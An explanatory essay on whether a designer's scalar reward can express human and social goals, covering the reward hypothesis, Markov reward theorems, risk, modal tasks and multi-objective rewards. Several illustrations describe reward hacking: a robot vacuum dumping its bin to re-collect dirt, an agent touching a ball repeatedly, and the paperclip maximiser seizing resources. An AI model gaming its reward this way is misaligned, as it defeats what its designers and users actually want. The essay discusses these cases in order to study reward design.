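# Why a designer's scalar reward is a poor model of what people and societies optimise

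## What is a designer's scalar reward, and what is said to be wrong with it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the program receives after each step, calculated by a rule that the system's designers choose. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play backgammon and Go, robots that walk, and language models. Because the reward is a scalar, a single number with no separate parts for speed, safety or cost, the designers have to combine everything they want into that number. Critics argue, for several different reasons, that such a number doesn't capture human goals, at least outside narrow tasks such as board games.

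### A cleaning robot and its score

The makers of a robot vacuum might score it on the dirt it collects. The agent is the part that learns and decides, here the robot's control program, and the environment is everything else. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as environment, so the robot's own motors and sensors are part of the environment, like the carpet. They also put the calculation of the reward outside the agent, because it defines the task and the agent must not be free to rewrite it.

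Time is divided into steps of, say, one minute. At each step the agent receives the state, which describes what room it is in, how full the bin is, how much charge remains and where the dirt lies. It then picks an action, such as moving, sucking or going back to the dock. A minute later it receives a new state and a reward, which is the number of grams of dirt it picked up in that minute. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each state ("if the battery is low, dock; otherwise head for the nearest dirt"), and the agent learns by changing its policy in response to the rewards.

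The aim is a large total over time, which may mean passing up reward now. Sutton and Barto call this total the return and write it

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where R is the reward at each step and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0 only the next minute matters. At γ = 1 a robot that works forever could pile up an infinite total under many different policies, which would leave no way to compare them. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats 1 − γ as the chance that the work ends at the next step, so that with steps of a tenth of a second γ = 0.95 amounts to looking about two seconds ahead. The designer picks γ as well as the reward, and with it how far ahead the agent looks.

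Suppose the flat holds 30 grams of dirt, the robot can pick up 10 grams a minute, and γ is 0.9. A policy of cleaning up and then stopping earns 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. A policy of cleaning up, spending a minute tipping the bin out on the carpet, and starting again earns rewards of 10, 10, 10, 0 over and over, for a discounted return of about 79. Russell and Norvig (1995) gave a similar warning in a footnote to *Artificial Intelligence*, that a clever agent scored on dirt cleaned up will bring in a fresh load every morning. They add that a clean floor, which is what the owner wants, is harder to measure than the weight of the dirt. Lecture slides for the course *CS143* suggest instead giving one point for each clean square at each time step, and perhaps subtracting one for each move. Under that score, tipping out the bin loses points.

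Both scores are Markov rewards, meaning they depend only on the latest step. A bonus for having visited every room since Monday would not be Markov unless the state included a log of visited rooms.

### The reward hypothesis

Much of the field assumes that a score of this kind can represent any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) credits the idea to a 2004 statement by Sutton. According to his reward hypothesis, every goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward.

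"Expected" means averaged over chance. A robot that always collects 20 grams and a robot that collects either 40 grams or nothing on a coin toss get the same expected score, so a designer who cares about the difference has to build it into the reward. "Well thought of" is vaguer, and Bowling and colleagues make it precise by treating a goal as a preference relation, a record of which of two outcomes, or gambles over outcomes, is at least as good as the other. A reward function captures the goal if it ranks policies in the same order as the preferences do. Using this definition, they proved exactly which preferences a Markov reward can capture.

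A good deal hangs on the answer. Bowling and colleagues set the hypothesis beside the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning is sufficient for building artificial intelligence. (Silver and colleagues' later "reward is enough" hypothesis, that intelligence itself can be understood as serving reward maximisation, is a separate proposal.)

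Sutton and Barto concede that expressing goals as rewards might look limiting, but defend it on practical grounds with examples. A designer can reward a walking robot in proportion to its forward motion, subtract one point for every step a maze-runner takes before it escapes, or give a can-collecting robot one point per can. They allow that the framework may fail to represent some decision problems usefully, and they set an exercise in which students look for clear exceptions.

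### The one who wants and the one who is rewarded

In the textbook's examples, "we" want something and the agent maximises its reward. Sutton and Barto say it is critical that the rewards truly indicate what "we" want accomplished. The designer and the agent are different parties, and only the reward conveys the goal from one to the other. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice first has to decide what the task is, then express it in a signal that Bob can learn from. She may know far more about the environment than Bob can perceive. For example, the owner of the flat sees a scuffed wall that the robot's sensors don't register.

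An agent can do better by its designer's measure of success when it is given a different reward. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this by giving designer and agent separate reward functions. A simulated bird lived in a small grid with three dead-end corridors, one of which held a worm. When the bird ate it, another worm appeared at the end of a different corridor. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible, but the bird could not see a worm until it stood on it. When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate about one worm in 116,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate one in 167. The researchers then searched for a better reward and found one that put a small weight on eating and a weight nearly seven times larger on doing things the bird had not done lately in the same spot. With that reward, the bird ate a worm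 about every 13 steps.

This is in tension with Sutton and Barto's advice to reward only what the designer wants achieved, never the means to it. The conflict depends on how limited the agent is. In a version where the bird could see the worm and plan eight steps ahead, far enough to reach it from anywhere, the designer's measure did as well as any other reward. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that this holds for unlimited agents in general. For the limited agents that people build, the reward that trains the agent best can differ from the designer's measure of success.

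### Four claims in one argument

The case against the designer's reward contains four claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

1. There are goals that no scalar reward can express.
2. Designers write down the wrong reward even when a right one exists.
3. People do not behave as maximisers of any single reward.
4. Societies have no single reward to maximise.

A mathematical proof can settle whether a reward can express a given goal. To prove that no reward can, one has to state the goal exactly, fix what the reward may depend on, and show that every reward function puts some pair of policies in the wrong order. *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, by Skalse and Abate, offers such proofs for three families of task: those with several objectives, those that call for caution about risk, and "modal" ones, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. The proofs are about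 scalar Markov rewards, so a defender can try enlarging the state, as with the log of visited rooms, until the latest step carries the missing history. A defender can also argue that the goal is incoherent and that nobody should want a machine to pursue it.

Case histories and experiments can test the complaint that designers choose the wrong reward. A case is good evidence for it when the system scores well, the designer rejects what it did, and a corrected reward then produces what the designer had in mind. The bin-tipping robot is such a case if a reward that counts clean squares fixes its behaviour. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent gets a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Evidence against the complaint would be a record of designers getting the reward right across broad tasks, or of ordinary testing catching their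 errors before anyone relies on the system. The complaint assumes that a right reward exists, so it cannot explain the same failure as the complaint that no reward would have worked. Someone can therefore accept the reward hypothesis in full and still believe that designers usually get the reward wrong.

The evidence about people comes from psychology and economics. If a person steadily prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function (a numerical score for outcomes whose expected value reproduces the person's preferences) can match their choices. Such findings support the claim, but less strongly if the odd choices are noise, or shortcuts that a brain with limited memory takes towards a consistent end. Bowling and colleagues instead distinguish expressing a goal from the behaviour that emerges in pursuing it. Someone who saves badly for retirement may still have a coherent goal of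 being comfortable at seventy. If they are right, irrational behaviour alone does not refute the reward hypothesis, though it remains a serious difficulty for inferring a person's reward from their behaviour.

Even if every individual had a flawless utility function, a scalar reward might still be a poor model of what a society optimises, because its members want different things. A proof that every rule for merging their rankings breaks some condition people refuse to give up would support this claim. A workable social welfare function, a rule that turns many people's preferences or wellbeing into one ranking for the group, would count against it if people with opposed interests accepted the rule even when it went against them.

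### Why a reward that works in a game may fail outside it

The critics object to using a designer's scalar reward in general settings, where the work has no natural end, one system has to do many different jobs, and situations come up that nobody foresaw. Chess has none of these features. Its rules define winning, so the designer can give +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else, and no move affects anything off the board. A chess designer can still choose the wrong reward. Sutton and Barto warn that an agent rewarded for taking pieces might find ways to take them while losing the game. But the designer can get the right reward from the rules, and can spot the mistake quickly when the agent loses.

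The flat has no rulebook, yet a reward function assigns a number to every situation the robot can get into, including the ones its makers never considered. If they did not think about walls, the robot gets no penalty for scuffing one. If they did, someone still has to decide how bad a scuff is compared with a gram of dirt. Abel and colleagues, in the paper with Alice and Bob, cite Michael Littman and co-authors on how hard it is to put a meaningful dollar figure on a scuffed wall or a clean fork dropped on the floor.

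Even inside a game, rewards are hard to write when the tasks vary widely. Murphy describes MineDojo, a project that trained agents in the video game Minecraft on goals stated in plain English, such as shearing a sheep to get wool. It can be hard to tell from a single frame whether the agent has done this, so the team trained a separate model on a large collection of videos paired with text and used it to score the last several frames against the stated goal. The team did not have to write a reward rule for shearing sheep, but the agent's reward was now another network's estimate of success.

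### Two assumptions to drop and one to handle with care

Some researchers within the field share part of this unease. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) think that reinforcement learning could become the general science of intelligent agents, but that three habits of thought stand in the way. They would drop two of them outright. One is the "environment spotlight": the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but none of an agent. The other is treating learning as a search for a solution, after which learning can stop. This suits backgammon better than it suits the flat, where the furniture moves and a baby arrives, and they would rather study agents that keep adapting.

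"Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning" lists the reward hypothesis as its last dogma, but grants that it hardly deserves the name, since Sutton offered it as a hypothesis and it led to many of the field's best results. Anyone who writes down a Markov reward accepts certain conditions on the goal, whether or not they notice. One is that any two outcomes must be comparable, so that a walk on the beach is better than breakfast, worse, or exactly as good. Some philosophers deny that all values are like that. The paper advises designers to know what a reward function commits them to, and to stay open to other ways of stating goals, such as constraints, logical formulas or explicit attitudes to risk. This argument is about which goals a reward can express, so it doesn't directly support the claims about careless designers or divided societies.

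Hadi wrote up a 2026 seminar on the paper in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*. At the seminar, the neuroscientist Michael DeWeese defended reward on practical grounds. He argued that brains seem to have a common currency, roughly dopamine, that works for both beach walks and apples, and that apparent inconsistencies may come from the approximations a limited brain has to make. Another participant, Thomas Ringstrom, suggested that preferences might derive from empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. Abel agreed with DeWeese that the commitments behind a reward function are worth understanding whether or not one uses it. Hadi thought adaptation was the least developed part of the proposal, because it was still unclear what an agent is supposed to adapt to, and over what timescale.

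## Which goals can a single reward function express?

Bowling and colleagues give five conditions on the preferences behind a goal. A Markov reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet all five. Four of the conditions come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who worked out in the 1940s when a single numerical score can represent someone's preferences among gambles.

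The outcomes here are histories, which are finite records of what the agent observed and did at each step, such as "hall dirty, suck; hall clean, drive to kitchen". Because chance affects what happens, the preferences must also rank gambles over histories, say a 70% chance of one and a 30% chance of another. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) calls such a gamble a lottery, as economists do. The goal is defined without reference to the environment, which only limits the histories an agent can bring about.

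### The four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms

Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana satisfies this axiom, but someone who has no view on how the two compare violates it.

Transitivity rules out circular preferences. If you like apples at least as much as bananas, and bananas at least as much as chocolate, you must like apples at least as much as chocolate.

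The independence axiom concerns gambles that share an outcome. Suppose you prefer an apple to a banana, and you are choosing between two coins with the same weighting. The first gives you an apple on heads, the second gives you a banana on heads, and both give you chocolate on tails. Independence requires you to prefer the first coin, whatever the weighting, because tails gives the same result either way. Economists were sceptical of this axiom at first, and most of the problems described below come from it.

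Continuity requires that, for any three ranked outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. If you prefer apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate, there must be some odds at which you would be indifferent between a guaranteed banana and a gamble that gives you either an apple or chocolate. A person with a severe chocolate allergy might refuse any gamble that includes chocolate, however small the chance, and so violate the axiom.

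Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if a utility function exists whose expected value ranks all lotteries in the same order. The scores come from the break-even gambles. Suppose chocolate scores 0 and an apple scores 10. If a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of chocolate is as good as a banana, the banana scores 7. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are with temperature, but the preferences fix everything else.

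### A reward with a perfect memory

Once a utility function u exists, a reward follows with no further assumptions. Let h be the history so far and t the latest step. Pay the agent the change in utility that the step brings:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

where h · t is the old history with the new step on the end. When the rewards are added up without discounting, every intermediate term cancels, and the total is the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the empty one. An agent that maximises the expected total therefore maximises expected utility. For anyone who accepts the four axioms and lets the reward depend on the whole past, the reward hypothesis is trivially true.

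A reward that depends on the past can require too much memory. An agent needs only a short log to calculate a bonus for visiting every room, but a utility function can depend on any detail of the past, and Bowling and colleagues point out that a limited agent, or even a limited outside observer, may be unable to calculate the reward. The number of possible histories also grows very quickly. If an agent takes one of ten possible steps each minute, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after twenty minutes, and an agent that had to learn a separate reward for each would never finish.

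### Temporal indifference and the Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues' own axiom, temporal γ-indifference, picks out the goals that need no such memory. Take two histories, A and B, and put the same step t in front of each. The step may shrink the difference in value between them, but only by a factor that depends on t and nothing else:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

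with γ(t) between 0 and 1. Because the axiom is meant to be about preferences, the paper states it with gambles in place of utilities. Suppose that A is an afternoon in which the robot cleans the whole flat, B is an afternoon in which it cleans one room, and t is a minute's wait at the dock. If γ(t) is 1, the owner must be indifferent between two coin tosses. One gives the wait followed by A on heads, and B on tails. The other gives the wait followed by B on heads, and A on tails. Both tosses give an even chance of each afternoon and an even chance of a minute's wait, so the owner must not mind which afternoon the wait delays.

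A Markov reward follows in two lines. Let B be the empty history, set its utility to 0, and write r(t) for the utility of the single step t. The equation becomes

$$u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

Applying it again to each step of A in turn makes the utility of a history a discounted sum of rewards, each of which depends on only one step. By the Markov Reward Theorem, preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward and discount function reproduce them. Bowling and colleagues have also written the result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

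In the theorem, the goal determines the discount, γ, which can differ from step to step. We can recover γ by comparing the value of taking a step twice in a row with the value of taking it once. If one minute of cleaning is worth 10 and two consecutive minutes are worth 19, the second minute is worth 9 and γ is 0.9. A designer who sets γ to 0.9 because it makes training run smoothly is therefore making a claim about what the owner wants. Silviu Pitis had already argued in 2019 that no single fixed discount can capture every preference that people might call rational.

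*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts that the theorem settles the reward hypothesis as stated, but argues that open-ended evolution is goal-directed in a way the hypothesis does not cover. Researchers can now determine whether a reward can express a particular goal by checking the goal against the axioms, but people can still disagree about whether a goal that violates them is sensible.

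### When the goal belongs to the designer

So far the histories have been the agent's own, but the theorem also covers a designer's goals. The histories are then records of what the designer observes, and the five axioms apply to the designer's preferences over those records. The designer calculates each reward, discounts it and passes the result to the agent.

Suppose the owner subtracts 5 points for each scuffed wall, but the robot cannot sense scuffs. The robot might act the same way during two different minutes that look identical to it, and receive 10 points for one and 5 for the other. The reward is Markov in the owner's record, so it expresses the owner's goal whether or not the robot can learn from it.

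The designer's record can also include a memory of past events. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a way to do this, called a reward machine. It has a finite number of internal modes, switches between them when certain events occur, and gives a reward that depends on the current mode. In the paper's example, an agent mines ore and carries it to a marketplace. It receives 1 if it collected gold, 1.1 if it collected platinum, and nothing if it did things in the wrong order or stepped on a trap. The reward for reaching the marketplace depends on events many steps earlier, which the machine's mode tracks. Adding the mode to the state makes the reward Markov again, so standard learning methods work.

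Repairs of this kind work only if the goal fails temporal indifference and nothing else. If a goal breaks one of the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, no utility function exists for the reward to reproduce, even with a perfect memory.

### A limit on average safety

A common kind of engineering goal does break them. Suppose the owner of a warehouse robot wants as much output as possible, provided the robot's average safety score is at least 0. The robot has three plans and can also toss a coin to choose between them.

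| Plan | Average output | Average safety | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 3 | −1 | No |
| C | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| A or C, on a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| B or C, on a coin toss | 1.5 | 0 | Yes |

The owner prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. Under independence, the owner should also prefer a half-and-half mixture of A and C to a half-and-half mixture of B and C. But both mixtures are within the limit, and the one with B produces 1.5 units while the one with A produces 0.5. The owner therefore prefers the mixture with B, which violates independence.

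Continuity fails with the same numbers. The owner ranks A above C and C above B, so continuity requires some gamble between A and B to be exactly as good as C. No such gamble exists, because any chance of B pulls average safety below 0 and makes the gamble worse than C, and with no chance of B the gamble is just A, which is better than C.

A designer might try to solve this by adding λ points of reward for each unit of safety. Plan A then earns 1 and plan B earns 3 − λ, so A scores higher only if λ is more than 2. The coin toss with B earns 1.5 and the coin toss with A earns 0.5 + 0.5λ, so the B toss scores higher only if λ is less than 2. No value of λ gives both results. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, the full version of a paper first called *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove more generally that whenever a scalar reward can reproduce a ranking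 based on several measures, a weighted sum of those measures can too. A scalar reward can therefore express a goal with a limit only in degenerate cases, such as when every policy meets the limit or none can. A designer could instead keep the measures separate in a vector reward, but would still need a rule for trading them off.

Skalse and Abate accept that it is much easier for a reward to put the best plan first than to rank every plan correctly. Any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some Markov reward. They still ask for the whole ranking because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the mediocre ones that training does find. In the warehouse, no reward can put the owner's best option alone in first place. That option is to toss a coin between B and C, and its expected reward is the average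 of theirs. The coin toss can therefore earn the highest reward available only if B alone earns just as much, although B breaks the safety limit every time.

Bowling and colleagues think the goal may be at fault. If the coin lands heads, the robot must carry out C, and if it lands tails, the robot may choose A or B. Before the toss, the owner's best plan is "B if tails". After tails has come up, C is no longer possible and B on its own breaks the limit, so the owner should want A. What the robot ought to do now therefore depends on how the coin might have landed but didn't. Bowling and colleagues call the requirement that rules this out sequential consistency, and find it much harder to reject than independence.

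The rule looks more reasonable for a fleet. If fifty robots carry out B while fifty carry out C, both outcomes actually happen, so the fleet's average safety really is 0. But then the owner's goal concerns the record of the whole fleet, and a reward calculated from that record could enforce the limit. The case against scalar reward is strongest when the limit applies to an average over possible outcomes, as with a cap on the probability of an accident.

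### Opposite actions

Abel and colleagues found a smaller case that involves no gambles. Suppose a robot vacuum alternates between the kitchen and the hall every minute, regardless of its actions, and can use either its brush or its suction in each room. The owner wants it to use a different tool in each room but doesn't care which tool it uses where. The state includes only which room the vacuum is in.

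There are four policies. Write BS for "brush in the kitchen, suction in the hall", and so on. Because the robot's choices have no effect on where it goes next, the return of each policy is a kitchen part plus a hall part. Let K(B) be the discounted total it earns in the kitchen by brushing there, H(S) the total it earns in the hall by using suction there, and likewise for the others. Then

$$V(BS) + V(SB) = K(B) + H(S) + K(S) + H(B) = V(BB) + V(SS)$$

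Under any Markov reward, the two mixed policies, BS and SB, have the same combined score as the two uniform policies, BB and SS. No such reward can therefore score both mixed policies above both uniform policies, because their combined score would then be higher. If the mixed policies tie for the best score, the uniform policies must also tie for it, since their combined score is the same and neither can exceed the best.

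The goal violates temporal indifference. The owner prefers suction in the hall if the robot brushed the kitchen, and the brush if it used suction there. The axiom allows an earlier step to weaken a preference between two continuations, but not to reverse it. Adding the last tool used to the state solves the problem here, because a reward of 1 for each change of tool is then Markov and favours the policies the owner wants. The same fix works for Abel and colleagues' other example, an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, once the state includes the direction of the last move.

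Whether a reward can express a goal can depend on how strictly one defines "express". Suppose the owner will accept anything except suction in both rooms. No reward can make the three acceptable policies exactly equal and better than the fourth, because the equation above would make the fourth equal to them too. But a reward of 1 for brushing and 0 for suction places all three above it. This reward is enough if the owner doesn't mind that brushing in both rooms scores higher than the other two acceptable policies.

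To see how common such failures are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no reward that expressed them, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. So the failures aren't confined to a few contrived examples. But designers don't choose goals by drawing policies at random, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would run into the problem.

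Given a complete description of a finite environment and a task, their test either constructs a suitable reward or establishes that none exists, in time that grows manageably with the size of the problem. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, suggest using it to detect when the state leaves out something the task depends on. Requiring a complete description seriously limits the test. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments while no one reward works in all of them, so a designer who isn't sure where the robot will operate may be unable to write a reward that is certain to work.

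### A preference about something that never happens

In Abel and colleagues' "steady state" case, two policies differ only in a place the agent never reaches. Suppose the flat has a cellar behind a locked door. If the robot were ever in the cellar, one policy would have it dock and the other would have it empty its bin on the floor. The owner approves only of the policy that docks. No reward can separate the two policies, because the robot never enters the cellar and so they always earn the same reward.

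Bowling and colleagues exclude this case before applying the axioms. They assume that one policy is better than another only if, from some point onwards, it always produces a better lottery over histories. The two policies produce identical histories, so under this assumption neither is better than the other.

This is reasonable if the door is certain to stay locked. Most owners who care about the cellar probably suspect that somebody will leave the door open one day. The policies then produce different lotteries, and a penalty for dirtying the cellar can distinguish them. A reward for events still cannot express a preference about the robot's dispositions for their own sake.

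### Caution about risk

Skalse and Abate start their discussion of risk with a choice between a policy that reliably earns 5 and a policy that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher expected return, 5.5, but a cautious owner may prefer the sure 5. Economists usually represent this caution with a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows. If the utility is the square root of the total, for example, the sure 5 has a utility of about 2.2, and the gamble has an expected utility of half of 3.3, or about 1.7.

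Skalse and Abate prove that the square root cannot be built into the reward for each step when the discount factor is 0.5 or more, which covers nearly all practical work. If two Markov rewards rank every conceivable infinite sequence of states and actions in the same order, their returns can differ only in zero point and unit. This also rules out a logarithm or any other nonlinear function of the return.

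Most of these conceivable sequences could never happen in a given environment. Skalse and Abate grant that, in an environment that branches like a tree and never returns to an earlier state, a suitable reward can produce any curve. They give this little weight because the designer would need to know the environment in detail and design a new reward for each new environment.

Adding memory helps here too, because a curved utility satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and fails only temporal indifference. In a task without discounting, the state can include the running total, and the reward at each step can be the change in that total's square root. Moving from 0 to 4 then earns 2 points, and moving from 4 to 9 earns 1. This is the history-based reward with one number in place of the whole history. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with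 Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call the running total a stock and examine which goals the method can handle. The method reduces a goal to ordinary reward maximisation only if the goal can be written as an expected utility and, roughly speaking, discounting does not change the ranking.

Penalties on variance are harder to express. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second payment of 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first payment, so that the total is always 1. This requires the agent to remember the first payment, and adding it to the state solves this problem. But a variance penalty can also violate independence. If each lottery's score is its average minus its variance, a certain 1 scores 1 and an even chance of 0 or 3 scores −0.75. If each is then replaced with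 a coin toss between it and a certain 10, the scores become −14.75 and about −13.4, which reverses the order. No utility function can represent that goal, however much the agent remembers. Whether a scalar reward can express caution therefore depends on the kind of caution the designer wants.

### Always being able to get back

Skalse and Abate's example of a modal task requires an agent to always be able to return to its starting state, even if it never does.

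Suppose a robot is told to stay only in places it can leave, and it spends an afternoon cleaning a cellar with the door shut. In one house the cellar door opens from the inside, and in another it doesn't. The robot never tries the door, so its record of the afternoon is the same in both houses. A utility function over such records must give the two afternoons the same score, even though the robot obeyed the instruction only in the first house.

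A modal task refers to what is possible, such as requiring a household robot to avoid places from which it cannot return. Skalse and Abate prove that for any modal task and any one known environment, some ordinary reward ranks the policies correctly. In the robot's case, the designer can list the places from which it cannot return and penalise each of them. But that list changes from house to house, so no single reward works in every environment. The same is true of every modal task unless its reference to possibility makes no real difference.

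A defender can make the reward Markov by enlarging the designer's record again to include, at every step, whether the robot could still get back. But somebody has to work out the answer for each house, and Skalse and Abate object that this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let an agent pursue a task in an environment that nobody has mapped. This objection is practical, about labour and knowledge, and is strongest outside narrow tasks. They also give a good reason for wanting modal instructions. A robot that trains in an imperfect simulation is safer if it avoids places close to danger as well as the danger itself, since the simulation may understate the risk.

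Machines may still be able to learn a task that no Markov reward expresses. Skalse and Abate point to existing learning algorithms for goals with limits, several kinds of caution, and some modal tasks. Those algorithms maximise something other than the expected sum of one Markov reward.

### Reward as notation

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, use the linguistic distinction between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning, to describe these results. They treat reward as syntax and the preferences over policies that it produces as its semantics.

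A reward of 7 means nothing without a scale. Suppose chocolate scores 0, a banana 7 and an apple 10. If the scale instead ran from −100 for chocolate to 100 for an apple, the banana would score 40, and the preferences would be the same. Two reward functions that look quite different can also make the same behaviour optimal.

Adding a bonus to a reward can change which behaviour is best. Suppose a runner training for the Boston marathon sets an extra goal of beating the previous day's time. If improvement earns a bonus and getting slower carries no penalty, the best plan is to slow down and improve repeatedly. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues worked out what form the bonus must take to leave the best behaviour unchanged. In essence, the runner must lose as much for slowing down as they gain for speeding up again. A robot vacuum that tips out its bin to collect the dirt again is exploiting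 the same missing penalty. If it lost 30 points for dumping 30 grams of dirt, it would gain nothing by doing so.

If a reward's meaning is a preference, then whether rewards can express all goals depends on which preferences count as goals. Skalse and Abate count any ranking of policies as a goal, and find many that no Markov reward can express. Bowling and colleagues count preferences over lotteries of histories, and find that a reward can express exactly those that satisfy five axioms. The theorems are compatible, even though Skalse and Abate call the reward hypothesis false and Bowling and colleagues call it settled.

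Abel and Ho add that people choose a notation partly for convenience. Markov rewards are convenient because they suit dynamic programming, a family of methods that calculate how good a state is from the states likely to follow it. Abel and Ho list constraints, explicit attitudes to risk and temporal logic (a formal language for statements about when things happen) as notations that can express more.

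### Representing behaviour and explaining it

It is possible to make reward functions so flexible that they fit everything. Take any policy π that always does the same thing in the same state, and define

$$r(s, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where s is the state and a the action. The agent earns a point whenever it does what it was going to do anyway. This is a perfectly good Markov reward, and π maximises it. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the idea with a creature that just twitches on the ground. It too maximises expected utility, if its utility is 1 for doing whatever it in fact does.

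Rohin Shah's essay *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* traces the problem to the choice of outcomes. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem reveals little when the outcomes are entire histories of the universe, because a preference over histories can favour any sequence of events. Someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for chocolate, and a third to get the apple back seems to have circular preferences. But if the outcomes are histories, an apple after three swaps is a different outcome from an apple after none, and this person may like swapping. The theorem is more informative when the outcomes are snapshots of the world at one moment, but Shah objects that snapshots leave out some of what people care about, such as how a thing came about.

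Each addition to the state that this section uses as a repair lets a reward express more goals, but the claim that an agent maximises some reward then rules out less behaviour. A reward helps to explain behaviour when someone can write it down in advance and use it to predict what the agent will do in a new situation. A reward of 1 for "whatever the robot did" fits a robot that cleans the flat, a robot that twitches and a robot that drives into the wall all day, and nobody can specify which actions it rewards until they have watched the robot. A designer can state a reward of "grams of dirt picked up per minute" before switching the robot on, and anyone who thinks it through can predict that a capable robot will empty its bin onto the carpet to collect the dirt again.

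## Would several rewards do better than one?

The warehouse owner who wants output within a safety limit could give the robot separate numbers for output and safety at every step. Supporters of vector rewards think designers should do this routinely. Their opponents think a single number is enough, and made their best-known argument for it in 2021.

### The case for one number

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Reward is enough* that the pursuit of reward can explain intelligence and all the abilities that go with it. Unlike Sutton's reward hypothesis, their claim is about what an agent has to learn to pursue any one goal. A squirrel that wants to avoid hunger must recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about where they are. A kitchen robot scored on cleanliness would have to handle crockery, predict messes from conversation and persuade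 children to make fewer of them.

"Reward is Enough" has its best evidence in AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward that depended only on whether it won or lost. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives, and had struggled to combine the results. AlphaZero learned all these skills together by pursuing one objective.

Silver and colleagues reply that a scalar can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", along with trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a special case, and argue that solving the general problem will solve the special cases too.

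TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and complains that it is repeatedly asserted without specific evidence. That criticism is harsh given the Go results. But outside games and a few robotics tasks, the hypothesis is a conjecture, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee of how quickly an agent would learn.

*Reward is enough* (Silver and colleagues, 2021) argues that almost any reward would produce intelligence in a rich enough world. Its example is an agent that earns a point for each round pebble it collects, and that might learn about tides, invent tools and found a pebble-collecting company. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) points out that this example closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips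 enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. If almost any reward can produce a capable agent, the agent's capability is no evidence that its designer chose the right reward, or that one number is a good statement of what people want.

Vamplew and colleagues agree that a scalar reward is enough for some abilities, including learning and imitation, but they reject the idea that it is the general case. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method that handles vectors also handles scalars, but the reverse is not true.

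### A dent in the frontier

Simple geometry explains the disagreement over weighted combinations. Suppose the flat's owner cares about cleaning and quiet, and the robot vacuum has three programmes for the evening.

| Programme | Cleaning | Quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Full power | 10 | 0 |
| Half power | 4 | 4 |
| Standby | 0 | 10 |

A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. All three programmes pass this test. The Pareto frontier is the set of all such policies, and a designer who wants a single reward has to pick a point on it by scalarisation, which means turning the vector into one number. The usual way is to give cleaning a weight w between 0 and 1, give quiet the remaining 1 − w, and add:

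$$\text{score} = w \times \text{cleaning} + (1-w) \times \text{quiet}$$

Full power then scores 10w, standby scores 10(1 − w), and half power scores 4 whatever the weight. Half power matches or beats full power only if w is at most 0.4, and matches or beats standby only if w is at least 0.6, so no weight selects it. On a graph of the two objectives, half power lies below the straight line that joins the other two options. If it scored 6 on each objective, it would lie above the line, and any weight between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

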